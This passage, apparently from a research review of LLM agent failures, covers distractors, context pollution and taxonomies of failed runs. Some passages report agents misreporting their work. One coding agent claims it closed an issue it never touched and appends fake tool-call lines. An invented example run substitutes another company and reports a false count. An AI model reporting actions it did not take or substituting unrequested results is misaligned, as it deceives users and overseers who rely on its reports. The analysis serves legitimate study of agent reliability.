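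Granite, by contrast, succeeded more often on Q503 (19 of 30 runs) than on Q501 (13 of 30). The difference could be chance. It could also come from the table names, because Granite usually guessed names before looking them up. Its guess of "orders" was wrong in Q501, where the table is called "enterprise_orders", but would have been right in Q503. Plain table names may matter more to a model that guesses than the presence of an extra table or two.

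Q403 is the best evidence against the idea that distractors generally mislead agents. The folder contains four CSV files, and the agent needs only the one with the orders. Another file lists products with base prices, and the orders file has a quantity column, so an agent could have multiplied price by quantity here too. DeepSeek sampled each file, picked the right one and succeeded every time. The question's phrase "total value of all orders" is closer to the column name ORDER_AMOUNT than "revenue" is to ORDER_AMT.

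Roig's summary cites both Q403 and Q503 as tasks in which distractors misled agents. But in the detailed notes on Q403, Roig does not attribute any failure to an irrelevant file. One of Granite's scripts opened the unneeded customers file along with the orders file, but it failed because of extra backslashes in the code. Roig attributes Maverick's nine failures to repeating text, an overly broad reading of a region's name, and the missing ".0". Granite's failures came mostly from estimating totals by eye and from broken code.

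To explain Q503, Roig suggests that a model may treat everything in its context as if it were there to be used. Roig calls this a "Chekhov's gun" effect, borrowing the phrase from Anthropic researchers. Anton Chekhov advised that a gun on the wall in the first act should go off later in the play, because a story should contain nothing unnecessary. The explanation is plausible, since most exam questions and textbook exercises give students only the figures they need.

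The hypothesis does not fully fit the traces. An agent that tried to use everything should also have queried employees and suppliers, and Roig reports no such queries. The agents used only the one extra column that completed a familiar formula. Researchers could test the hypothesis by repeating the question separately with BASE_PRICE removed, with the three unneeded tables removed, and with ORDER_AMT renamed "ORDER_REVENUE". If renaming the column ended the failures, the ambiguous label would be the better explanation.

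### Experiments that vary the irrelevant material

Controlled experiments keep the question the same and change the text around it. In an early example, *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to arithmetic word problems and found that models solved fewer of them.

*Context Rot*, by Hong, Troynikov and Huber (July 2025), tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on much longer texts. The three work at Chroma, which makes a database for finding relevant text, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. In one experiment, they asked the models what the best writing advice from a college classmate had been. Within a long collection of essays or papers, they had hidden a sentence with the answer, which was to write every week. They then added one or four distractors, such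 as a sentence saying that the best tip from a college professor was to write every day.

Hong and colleagues found that one distractor lowered performance and four lowered it further. The effect grew as the text got longer, and some distractors lowered performance more than others. Most of these results appear as charts without exact figures, and the distractor tests used only one hidden sentence per topic.

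When unsure, Claude models tended to reply that they could not find an answer, whereas GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. Both count as failures in the experiment, but failing to find an answer is much less harmful to a user than giving a wrong one confidently.

In another experiment, the models answered 306 questions about past conversations with a user. One version of the prompt contained only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens on average, and the other contained the whole history, about 113,000 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. This setup is closer to how people use chat assistants, but it cannot separate the effect of irrelevant content from that of length, because including the irrelevant content also made the prompt longer.

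*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that cutting a long text may remove material the model needs along with the distractors. If the score falls, removing the distractors may still have helped, but less than losing the needed material hurt.

### Distractors in tool-using tasks

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested tasks closer to an agent's work. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, adds material to 11 existing test sets, including the airline and retail tasks of tau-bench. Each task has four versions: one clean, one with a random document, one with an unrelated chat history, and one with a "hard negative", a passage that another model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table gives the scores of the four largest or best-known models on the retail tasks.

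| Model | Clean | Random document | Unrelated chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 | 63.5 | 37.7 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 63.9 | 36.1 | 36.1 | 26.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 67.8 | 56.9 | 32.2 | 25.4 |

All four models lost more than half of their clean score when the context contained a hard negative. The unrelated chats hurt three of the models more than the random documents did. This may be because an old chat looks like an earlier part of the same conversation, so an agent may have trouble telling which customer and request it is dealing with. Hard negatives did less damage in the airline tasks, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 52.0 to 44.0.

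Lee and colleagues' headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, is for a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and compares harmonic means, a kind of average that very low scores dominate. The model's retail score fell from 10.2 to 0.8, which pulled down the whole average. The losses are smaller but still large with an ordinary average of the same 11 scores. The 80% drop becomes about 45%, and the reported 38% drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro becomes about 29%.

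Lee and colleagues also compared models that answered directly with the same models working as agents, with tools such as a search function and a calculator. The agents did better on clean tasks but worse with every kind of added material. The researchers suggest that agents rely on whatever their tools return, carry mistaken ideas from one step to the next, and retrieve more irrelevant text when confused, though they did not measure these explanations separately. Developers who test agents only on clean tasks may therefore see the benefit of tools and miss the harm.

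### How much misleading material it takes

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, varied the share of misleading passages while keeping the context length fixed. Models had to answer questions from a large set of passages, only one of which contained the answer. In one setup, the other passages were either filler sentences about green grass and blue sky, or "hard" distractors, Wikipedia passages on the question's topic that did not answer it. Gao and colleagues tested 200 questions for each combination of dataset, length and share of hard distractors.

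Adding a small share of hard distractors caused most of the loss of accuracy. On one dataset, with contexts of 128,000 tokens, 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total loss occurred as hard distractors rose from none to 10% of the distracting passages. That share would have been 10% if every hard distractor had done equal harm. The pattern held for most combinations of model, dataset and context length.

Gao and colleagues explain it through attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weigh the tokens in its context when producing the next one. The weights always add up to one, so whatever a distractor gains, the rest of the context loses. Suppose each token of a hard distractor attracts *r* times as much weight as a token of filler, and *p* is the share of hard distractors. In a long context, the weight on the correct passage, compared with its weight when all the rest is filler, is then approximately

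1 / (1 + *p*(*r* − 1)).

In one illustration, which corresponds to an *r* of about 55, replacing the first 10% of the filler with hard distractors cuts the attention weight on the correct passage by about 84%. Replacing the other 90% can remove only most of what remains. The measured figure is 58% rather than higher partly because accuracy doesn't follow attention exactly.

For an agent that collects documents, this means one batch of misleading search results could cause most of the drop in performance, and removing half of the misleading documents may help very little. An older test is consistent with this. With length and task held constant, *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) found a strong negative correlation between the density of distractors and performance, though only for one model.

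### Length or content

"Context rot" is a decline in performance as the input gets longer, and researchers disagree about its cause. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) replaced the irrelevant text with blank space and still found a decline in two small models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. However, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 scored perfectly at every length on one of the paper's tasks.

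Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that content matters far more when a model has to look something up. Liu hid a sentence of the form "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and asked for the code. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly at least 96% of the time when the rest of the text was random numbers, random words or a repeated sentence. When the rest was similar sentences about codes, accuracy was 11% to 21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

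Most of this loss came from sentences that gave a different code for the river. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models in the experiment were right 97% to 100% of the time when the text had no such sentence, and 25% to 52% of the time when it had at least one. Sentences about the codes of other things did little harm.

This result is strong evidence about contradictions but weaker evidence about distraction. If a text gives two codes for the river, and nothing in Liu's description of the task marks one as correct, even a perfect reader could only guess. The models did somewhat worse than guessing. On texts of 2,048 tokens with one rival code, the probability that Qwen2.5-1.5B assigned to the right answer fell to about a quarter of its earlier value, whereas an even guess would have halved it. An agent that finds such a contradiction in a customer's records should report it, but Liu's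 task did not allow that response.

Liu's experiments also do not rule out an effect of length on other kinds of task. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, adding blank space up to 4,096 tokens lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 59.1% to 36.0%, while ordinary filler text lowered it only to 57.5%. Agents both look things up and reason about what they find, so neither explanation is likely to cover all of their failures. In Q503, length is very unlikely to be the problem, because the descriptions of six small tables take up very little space.

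### The agent's own earlier errors

The clearest example of context pollution in Roig's study is the Maverick run that built its files and folders in the wrong directory. After its script created nothing, the get_cwd tool correctly returned the directory of the software running the agent, and Maverick started building there. The path from the instruction was still in its context, but Maverick did not return to it and used up its 20 rounds without finishing the work, even in the wrong directory.

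This was Maverick's only failure in 30 runs of the task. DeepSeek requested the same information at the start of 27 of its 30 runs and succeeded in all of them, so the tool result is not misleading in itself. The likely difference is that DeepSeek received the result before anything had gone wrong, while Maverick received it when it needed an explanation for a failure. Song and colleagues call this kind of mistake "state awareness failure", in which an agent is wrong about its current position in the environment.

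An earlier error can also help an agent. Maverick succeeded in 22 runs of the single-CSV task, and in 21 of them it first made a mistake, typically by guessing that a column was called "age" when it was "AGE_YRS". It got an average age of 0.0, noticed that this was impossible, looked up the column's name and corrected its code. The failed attempt stayed in the context, so the agent could see what to fix.

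Roig writes that Maverick often went from one mistake to a series of them. Traces alone cannot show that the early mistakes caused the later ones, since a hard task can also cause many errors in a run. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers have to plant the early errors themselves.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested how a model's earlier errors affect its later accuracy in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and a running total. On every turn, the model had to add the numbers for new words to the total. The task requires no planning, and everything the model needs is in its context. The researchers then wrote histories in which a chosen share of the model's earlier answers, from none to all, was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They judged each step by whether the model added correctly to its previous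 total, so an earlier error did not by itself make later answers count as wrong.

The models made new errors more often when the history contained more errors, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so a long history reduced accuracy by itself. Making models larger did not remove self-conditioning, but models that reasoned at length before answering were largely free of it. This is an important limit on Roig's findings, because all three of Roig's models ran without such reasoning.

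In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues studied ordinary conversations. They split complete instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code or database queries, into pieces that a simulated user revealed one turn at a time. Across 15 models, performance was 39% lower on average than when the models received the whole instruction at once. When the models received all the pieces in a single message, they did nearly as well as with the original instruction, so the splitting had not removed much information.

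The models' best results fell only moderately, but the gap between their good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. Laban and colleagues observed that models often offered a full solution before they had all the details, then relied on it too heavily when new details arrived. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of these early solutions, because a model in a split conversation also works with incomplete instructions most of the time.

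*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) tests the influence of earlier replies more directly by deleting the model's own replies from the context of real conversations, leaving only the user's messages. On a large share of turns, the new answers were no worse, partly because about 36% of the user's messages made sense without the rest of the conversation. In some cases where the deletion clearly improved the answer, the model had been repeating an error, an invented detail or a habit of style from its earlier replies. The researchers call this context pollution as well. Agent developers could not simply copy the method, since an agent needs to know which actions it has already taken.

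### False and outdated records

An outdated record was correct when the software saved it. Suppose an agent reads a settings file, changes a value and later needs that value again. Its context now contains both versions, and the old one is wrong only because the agent changed the setting. Liu describes earlier research on this problem, in which models read a series of new values for the same item and had to report the latest. Accuracy fell steadily towards zero as the updates accumulated. Unlike the river's codes, this task has a right answer, because the order of the updates shows which value is current.

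False records can do more than supply a wrong fact. They may also give the agent a pattern to imitate. TechNewsWorld's *The Safety Feature That Taught an LLM to Lie* describes a coding agent that worked in long sessions. To save space, its software replaced completed steps with short summaries. In long sessions, the agent began to report actions it had not taken. When a user asked it to close an item on a list of software problems, it replied that issue #377 was now closed. It had made no tool call, and the issue was still open. This is hallucinated compliance, and the records in the agent's context may explain how it arose:

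1. The agent closes an issue properly, with a tool call, and tells the user that it is done.
2. The software compresses this turn. The summary keeps the statement that the issue is closed but drops the tool call and its result.
3. After many such turns, the context contains a long series of requests followed directly by statements that the work is done.
4. The model continues the series. It receives a new request and produces a statement that the work is done.

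The developers tried to fix this by adding a line to each summary listing the tools the agent had called. They expected the line to remind the agent that every completed action needed a real tool call. But the line was ordinary text, which the agent could write too. It began ending its false reports with the same kind of line, naming tools it had not used. The software then compressed those reports into the history, where they looked exactly like the true ones and added to the pattern.

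The title's claim that a safety feature "taught" the model to lie is misleading if readers take it to mean training. The article describes nothing that would have changed the model's parameters. The same model called its tools correctly in short or new sessions, which suggests the pattern was only in the context. This explanation is plausible because models readily continue patterns from examples in their context, an ability called in-context learning.

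But the evidence for it is thin. The author, Avi Cavale, founded Quarterback, which sells an AI development platform. He does not name the model or report how often the failure occurred, and he calls part of the explanation a working hypothesis. The sessions with compressed histories were also the long ones, so length or accumulated errors could have contributed. A proper test would give the same model two histories of equal length, one with text summaries and one with the original tool calls, and count the false reports after each.

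False records can also end up outside the context. In the data-leakage study, an agent created calendar events from invented reservation details. An agent that opened the calendar in a later session would see no sign that the events were false, and deleting the old conversation would not remove them.

### Whether newer models still have the problem

The models in these experiments are older than the publication dates suggest. Liu's retrieval tests used models with at most 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues used Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3-Next, and the strongest model in NoisyBench is Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three studies includes Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so they don't measure how large the effects are in the leading models of late 2026.

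Models that do better on clean tasks are not necessarily more resistant to distractors. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average score in NoisyBench without distractors, but hard negatives reduced its score by 38%, compared with 30% for gpt-oss-120b. Extended reasoning largely prevented self-conditioning in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, but distractors still misled the models in NoisyBench, which all reason before they answer. Their accuracy on noisy tasks fell as their reasoning got longer, though this may be partly because models reason for longer about questions they find hard.

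The available evidence on agents built on newer models is less direct. The AGENTABSTAIN results cover GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and some of the benchmark's tasks contain two sources that disagree. But the overall scores also include tasks with missing tools, ambiguous instructions and other problems, so they do not measure how often conflicting information caused a failure.

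## Schemes for classifying agent failures

An overall score such as AGENTABSTAIN's mixes several kinds of failure. To separate them, researchers have to decide what to sort by, and that choice can change how they classify the same failed run. Song and colleagues describe an agent that had to report the average time a company took to handle customer service cases. The agent retrieved all the right times but got the average wrong.

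If an agent retrieves the correct times but gives the wrong average, the category of the failure depends on the scheme. A scheme based on visible behaviour classes it as an arithmetic error. One based on the step where the error arose puts it under calculation, because everything the agent retrieved was correct. One based on what the action was unfaithful to puts it under tool results, because the average does not match the times in the agent's context.

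The component at fault is harder to identify. When Song and colleagues gave the model only the list of times, it consistently calculated the average correctly. They conclude that the other material in its context had interfered with the calculation, so this arithmetic error is also a case of context pollution. Researchers can also sort failures by harm, as OpenAI did when it rated its coding agent's misbehaviour from 0 to 4. The harm from a wrong average depends on who uses it and for what.

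### Acting on a guess

Roig's four archetypes sort mostly by visible behaviour. Besides over-helpfulness and context pollution, they include premature action and fragile execution.

In premature action, the agent acts on a guess about something it could have looked up. Granite 4 Small did this in the one-question database task (Q501). It queried a nonexistent table called "orders" and got an error. It then listed the tables, found "enterprise_orders", guessed its column names and got another error. In 13 of 30 runs, it then retrieved the schema and wrote a correct query. In the failed runs, it either kept guessing column names or dropped the condition on the region.

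Granite succeeded in all 30 runs when given the hint to start with the schema tool (Q601). Evidently it could already write the query but did not look at the schema first unless told to. That one instruction removed both the repeated guessing and the dropped condition, which suggests failures that end differently can share a cause.

Agents also guess at values. In all ten of its failed runs on Q402, the CSV task with six questions, DeepSeek V3.1 had previewed only a few lines of each file. It sometimes took "inactive status orders" to mean every order whose status was not "active", which would wrongly include cancelled orders if the file had any. But in 27 of its 30 runs of Q501, the same model checked which region codes existed before using one. Whether a model acts prematurely can therefore vary by task. One difference between these tasks is that the agents had dedicated tools for databases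 but none for CSV files.

Whether a guess leads to failure depends partly on the environment. A wrong table name produces an error, so the agent can correct the name, but a wrong region code produces a count of 0, which the agent can mistake for a correct answer.

### Breaking down during execution

Fragile execution covers runs in which the agent has a workable plan but cannot carry it out. In the shorter line-copying task (Q301), Granite made tool-call errors, such as malformed JSON or two calls at once, in 8 of 30 runs. The software returned a message explaining the problem each time, but Granite recovered in only two of these runs. The other six were its only failures on the task.

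In a generation loop, the model repeats the same fragments of text instead of finishing its output. This happened in 14 of Llama 4 Maverick's 28 failures on Q402. In a run of the six-question database task, Maverick completed five of the six queries, then repeated fragments such as "Returns:" more than a thousand times.

Some loops began after a model copied a large block of data into its own code, but the 14 on Q402 did not. Maverick's code read the files normally, and Roig found no clear trigger in the logs, although the loops started while the agent was debugging. Roig attributes fragile execution to "cognitive load" but does not measure it, so the term describes the circumstances of the failure more than it explains the cause.

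### Failures that fit none of the four

The largest group of failures in the study does not clearly fit any of the archetypes. Of Granite's 154 failures, 87 were in the three CSV tasks. In most of these runs, it estimated the totals instead of calculating them in Python. It was not guessing a column name, replacing something missing or using a distractor, and its tool calls often worked. Premature action could be defined broadly enough to include these failures, but it would then include almost any careless answer.

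Roig's introduction gives a different list of patterns, which does include "tool use avoidance", along with semantic confusion (plausible but wrong assumptions about the data) and "last-mile" failures (correct reasoning that leads to incorrect output). The last two would cover several other cases. In 12 of its 28 failures on Q402, Maverick filtered orders by their identification number instead of their amount. Roig suspects that training data rarely contains thresholds as irregular as 24,734, and that the model therefore does not treat the number as a sum of money.

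Some of those 12 runs also ended in generation loops and are among the 14 above, so the two counts can't be added. The archetypes are useful names for recurring patterns, but they don't divide the failures into separate groups.

### Does recovery predict success?

Roig's most ambitious claim is that an agent's ability to recover from errors predicts its overall success better than getting things right at first. An agent can succeed by making no significant error, or by making one and recovering. If *c* is the share of runs without an error, and *r* is the share of the remaining runs in which the agent recovers, the success rate is

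*c* + (1 − *c*)*r*.

Roig's notes are detailed enough to calculate both for a few combinations of model and task.

| Model and task | No error | Error and recovery | Failure | *c* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite, copying two lines (Q301) | 22 | 2 | 6 | 73% | 25% |
| Maverick, one CSV file (Q401) | 1 | 21 | 8 | 3% | 72% |
| DeepSeek, one database question (Q501) | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100% | none needed |

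Nearly all of Maverick's successes on Q401 came from recovery, while all of DeepSeek's successes on Q501 came from inspecting the database before querying anything. The claim therefore holds for only some tasks.

Roig's comparison between models is also weak evidence for it. Three models would rank in the same order on two unrelated measures one time in six by chance. DeepSeek was also the best at avoiding errors in several tasks, so its high score could reflect either that ability or its ability to recover from errors. Roig rates recovery only in words, and the ratings conflict. A table rates Maverick "High" and Granite "Low" for using error messages to correct themselves, but the summary of Maverick's behaviour calls its recovery sometimes "much weaker than both DeepSeek and Granite".

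If a run counts as a recovery only when it ends in success, recovery will predict success partly by definition. A better test would record whether the agent corrected each error, whatever happened later, and would use many more models.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reports that METR attributes the growth in the length of tasks agents can complete mainly to better reliability and error recovery. This makes Roig's claim more plausible, but it does not separate recovery from general reliability. Agents also have to notice an error before they can recover from it. DeepSeek was the best of Roig's three models at recovery, yet it failed ten runs of the six-table revenue task with queries that produced no error message.

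### Schemes based on contradictions, steps and components

*MIRAGE-Bench* sorts hallucinated actions by what they are unfaithful to: the task instructions, the history of the run, or the agent's observations of its environment. In an example of the third kind, an agent in a simulated company had to message several people about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tried to switch to its conversation with Mark Johnson. The click failed and the screen still showed Mike's conversation, but the agent carried on as if the switch had worked, sending Mark's password to Mike.

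The benchmark distinguishes such actions from ordinary wrong ones. An agent that opens the wrong menu because it doesn't know the software has made a mistake but has not misrepresented anything in its context. The distinction matters for repairs, because teaching the agent about the software would help with the menu but not the password. The distinction can be hard to apply, because a trace does not always show why an agent chose an action.

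To reproduce these errors, the researchers freeze a run just before a risky decision and have a model produce only the next action. The decisions come from six kinds of situation:

- questions outside the agent's task
- unexpected changes in the environment
- unachievable goals
- unclear instructions
- earlier errors or repetition in the run
- pop-ups

Freezing the run lets researchers compare models fairly at the same point, but it cannot show whether an agent would have noticed and corrected its mistake one step later.

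Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, look for the step that caused a wrong answer. A step is responsible if the answer would have been right had the agent taken that step correctly and continued from there. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts:

*t*\* = min { *t* : *y* ≠ *a* and *y*(*t*) = *a* }

Here *a* is the correct answer, *y* is the answer the agent gave, and *y*(*t*) is the answer after correcting step *t*. The definition does not always pick out a step, because if a run has two independent errors, correcting either one alone may leave the answer wrong. In practice, human annotators found the responsible step by following errors backwards through the trace.

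Liu and colleagues then sort the errors into five categories and 14 subcategories. The categories are planning, retrieval, reasoning, tool use and interaction with people. They use "hallucination" more broadly than *MIRAGE-Bench* does, for any complete and plausible run with a wrong answer, so an ordinary arithmetic mistake counts.

Aegis, Song and colleagues' scheme, also classifies failures by an early error but excludes errors that the agent corrects without affecting the outcome. It divides each task into subtasks. For example, changing a flight to the cheapest option means retrieving the customer's profile, finding the reservation, finding the cheapest flight and making the change. The first subtask that fails determines the label, which is an exploration failure if the agent did not find the information it needed and an exploitation failure if it had the information but used it wrongly.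 Resource exhaustion is a separate category.

Other schemes sort failures by the part of the agent or system at fault. AgentErrorTaxonomy, from *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn from Failures* (2025), divides errors among memory, reflection, planning, action and the surrounding system. DEFT, from *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), covers agents that write research reports and groups 14 failure modes under reasoning, retrieval and generation.

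The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), classifies failures in systems where several agents work together. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) summarises its three categories. System design issues include violations of the task or role specification and missing stopping conditions. Inter-agent misalignment includes ignoring another agent's input. Task verification covers missing or incorrect checks of results. In one breakdown that Albayaydh and colleagues cite, the three categories accounted for about 42%, 37% and 21% of failures, respectively.

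Those shares depend on how the system works. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) points out that several of the misalignment modes can occur only if agents communicate, so a system with little communication will show fewer of them even if it is no better designed. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) presents another scheme, for agents that keep their information private from each other. Some of its failures, such as never discovering what another agent can do, are not in MAST. MAST's "loss of conversation history" does not arise when each agent has its own context.

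| Scheme | Main basis for sorting | Categories | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roig's archetypes | Visible behaviour | 4 | 900 traces, of which 276 failed |
| *MIRAGE-Bench* | What the action is unfaithful to | 3 | Risky decisions from six existing test environments |
| *AgentHallu* | Responsible step and type of activity | 5, with 14 subcategories | 693 traces, of which 443 have a wrong answer |
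| Aegis | First failed subtask | 3, with 6 failure modes | 142 failed traces from five kinds of task |
| AgentErrorTaxonomy | Component of the agent | 5 | Failed runs from three benchmarks |
| DEFT | Stage of research | 3, with 14 failure modes | About 1,000 research reports |
| MAST | Part of a multi-agent system | 3, with 14 failure modes | 1,642 traces from seven frameworks |
| *Beyond the Leaderboard* | Stage from reasoning to action | 6 | 27 papers |

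(The number of MAST traces comes from *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026).)

*Beyond the Leaderboard* tries to combine existing schemes instead of collecting new traces. Albayaydh and colleagues listed more than sixty failure categories from 27 papers and merged them into six clusters: tool calls, planning, long tasks, coordination between agents, safety, and the validity of benchmarks. They argue that the clusters are sound partly because earlier schemes, including MAST, make similar distinctions. But MAST was among the papers they built the clusters from, so some similarity is inevitable.

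The match is also looser than they suggest. They link MAST's verification category, which covers agents that fail to check their work, to their cluster on benchmark validity, which covers benchmarks with leaked answers or weak tests. None of the six clusters is specifically for false reports of success. Substitution is also hard to find, because the finding that models invent missing values instead of asking for them appears under tool calls.

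The synthesis is more useful for showing which failures have become less common. Albayaydh and colleagues report that agents have steadily improved at choosing and filling in a single tool call, while tasks with many turns remain much harder. Some types of malformed calls in Roig's traces would probably be rarer today.

### One run under four schemes

The following run is invented, but Roig observed similar steps in real traces. As before, the user wants to know how many orders Harlow Foods placed and the database has only Harrow Foods, so the correct answer is 0.

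1. The agent queries a table called "orders" and gets an error.
2. It retrieves the schema and finds the right table name.
3. It queries the orders for Harlow Foods and gets 0.
4. It lists the companies and finds no Harlow Foods.
5. It decides to use Harrow Foods instead, queries its orders and gets 12.
6. It writes 12 to the answer file.
7. It reads the file back, declares it correct and reports that Harlow Foods placed 12 orders.

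| Scheme | Label | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Roig's archetypes | Premature action | 1 |
| | Over-helpfulness | 5 |
| *MIRAGE-Bench* | Unfaithful to the task instructions | 5 |
| | Unfaithful to the history of the run | 7 |
| *AgentHallu* | Planning, retrieval or tool use | 5 |
| MAST | Failure to ask for clarification | 5 |
| | Disobeying the task specification | 5 |
| | Incorrect verification | 7 |

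The run fits two of Roig's four archetypes in sequence, then ends in hallucinated compliance, which is not among them. *AgentHallu* allows only one responsible step, which here is step 5, because correcting it would lead to the right answer. Correcting step 1 would not help, because the agent would still find no Harlow Foods and might well choose the same substitute. The category is less clear, because the scheme has separate subcategories for setting the wrong goal, making an inaccurate query and giving a tool the wrong input, and the agent did all three.

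Suppose that 100 failed runs followed this pattern. Researchers who labelled the first error in each run would count 100 premature actions. Those who labelled the last error would count 100 false reports. The rules of *AgentHallu* or Aegis would place all 100 errors at the point of substitution. Someone who compared the three results without knowing the rules might conclude that they described different agents.

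Labelling the earliest decisive error usually helps developers most, but it can hide later problems. After Song and colleagues changed the software for a set of 30 medical tasks, the number of GPT-4.1 runs that failed because the agent missed information fell from ten to zero. Failures from running out of turns or tokens rose from zero to four, because agents that had previously failed before reaching those limits now collected more data and used more turns and tokens.

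Ignoring errors that agents correct can also be misleading. In Q501, Granite guessed table names in both successful and failed runs, so guessing alone did not determine the outcome. But when an instruction stopped it from guessing, none of the runs failed.

Successful runs therefore need labels too, because a label that is common among failures gives little evidence of their cause unless it is much rarer among successes. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to both failed and successful runs. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, "incorrect verification" appeared in 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 66% and 14%.

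### How reliably people and models apply the labels

Even with a fixed scheme, people don't always choose the same label. In *AgentHallu*, before discussing their disagreements, ten graduate-level annotators agreed 98.9% of the time on whether a run had gone wrong, 81.9% on the category and 77.9% on the responsible step. These rates may be somewhat high because the annotators checked suggestions from language models, and two people who see the same suggestion are more likely to agree.

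Albayaydh and colleagues report that human annotators using MAST agreed with a kappa of 0.88, which is high for 14 categories. Roig reports no kappa for the archetypes.

Models did far worse than people at finding the responsible step. When Liu and colleagues gave 13 models the whole trace at once, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, identifying 41.1% of steps correctly, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. GPT-5 scored 32.7% in this setup and 42.7% when it went through the trace one step at a time, but the second method used more than three times as many tokens. GPT-5's accuracy also fell as traces got longer, from 40.3% for those of up to five steps to 23.9% for those of eleven or more.

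Errors in tool use were the hardest to locate. The abstract gives an accuracy of 11.6%, which is the average of the five proprietary models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 19.4%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 14.6% and GPT-5 4.9%. One of the subcategories is a required tool call that the agent never made, which leaves nothing in the trace to point to. This is a serious problem for detecting hallucinated compliance automatically, since many false claims concern calls that never happened.

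The test's design partly explains the gap between people and models. The annotators had the correct answer and a worked solution, while the models had only the question and the trace. Liu and colleagues had also removed the runs on which four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed completely, so accuracy on an ordinary collection of runs would probably be higher. The results also predate the leading models of late 2026.

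Other results look better for automated labelling. *Ask Your Advisor* reports that MAST's AI annotator had 94% accuracy against expert labels, with a kappa of 0.77. If accuracy here means simple agreement, these figures imply that chance alone would produce agreement about 74% of the time. Chance agreement could be that high if most of the 14 failure modes are absent from most runs, because an annotator would then often be right to mark a mode as absent. A kappa of 0.77 is still good, but recognising that a run contains some incorrect verification is easier than finding the exact step that made the answer wrong.

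Different models can also assign different causes to the same failure. *MAESTRO* (2026) used three additional models to judge failures from the final response and the correct answer, and they sometimes gave different causes despite having the same inputs and definitions. Without the trace, they had to infer the cause from the outcome. In the invented run above, the number 12 could come from a substituted company, a wrong filter or a guess.

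Roig dropped automated analysis because some of the plausible patterns it produced did not hold up when checked. The models had to discover the categories themselves, which is harder than applying existing ones. The attempts used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, as well as Qwen3-Next and GLM 4.6 with various prompts and purpose-built tools. By then KAMI had generated more than 200,000 traces, over 4 gigabytes of text, far more than any model's context could hold. Giving a model one trace at a time avoided that limit, but then the model could not identify which patterns recurred across runs.

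## Why agents fail in these ways, and whether they deceive

A label such as "over-helpfulness" describes a failure but does not explain why models are prone to it. Several researchers blame training. Put together, their arguments run as follows:

1. Training rewards outputs that a grader scores as complete.
2. A grader that cannot see the environment state gives a claimed or substituted result the same score as a real one.
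3. Training makes rewarded behaviour more common.
4. Agents therefore learn to claim results they did not produce and to substitute things nobody asked for.

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader can be a program, a person or another model.

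### Why guessing pays

The evidence for the first premise comes mostly from tests of factual knowledge. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that both training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, so guessing never lowers the expected score.

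OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives the example of a model guessing an unknown birthday. Each guess has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses will score about 10 points and make about 3,640 false statements, while a model that always answers "I don't know" will score 0.

A penalty for errors changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, the expected score of a guess is

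*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*,

which is above 0 only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 1, guessing pays only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3, it pays only above 75%. OpenAI's figures for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show how much the scoring rule matters. The last column applies a penalty of 1 to the published percentages.

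| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers.

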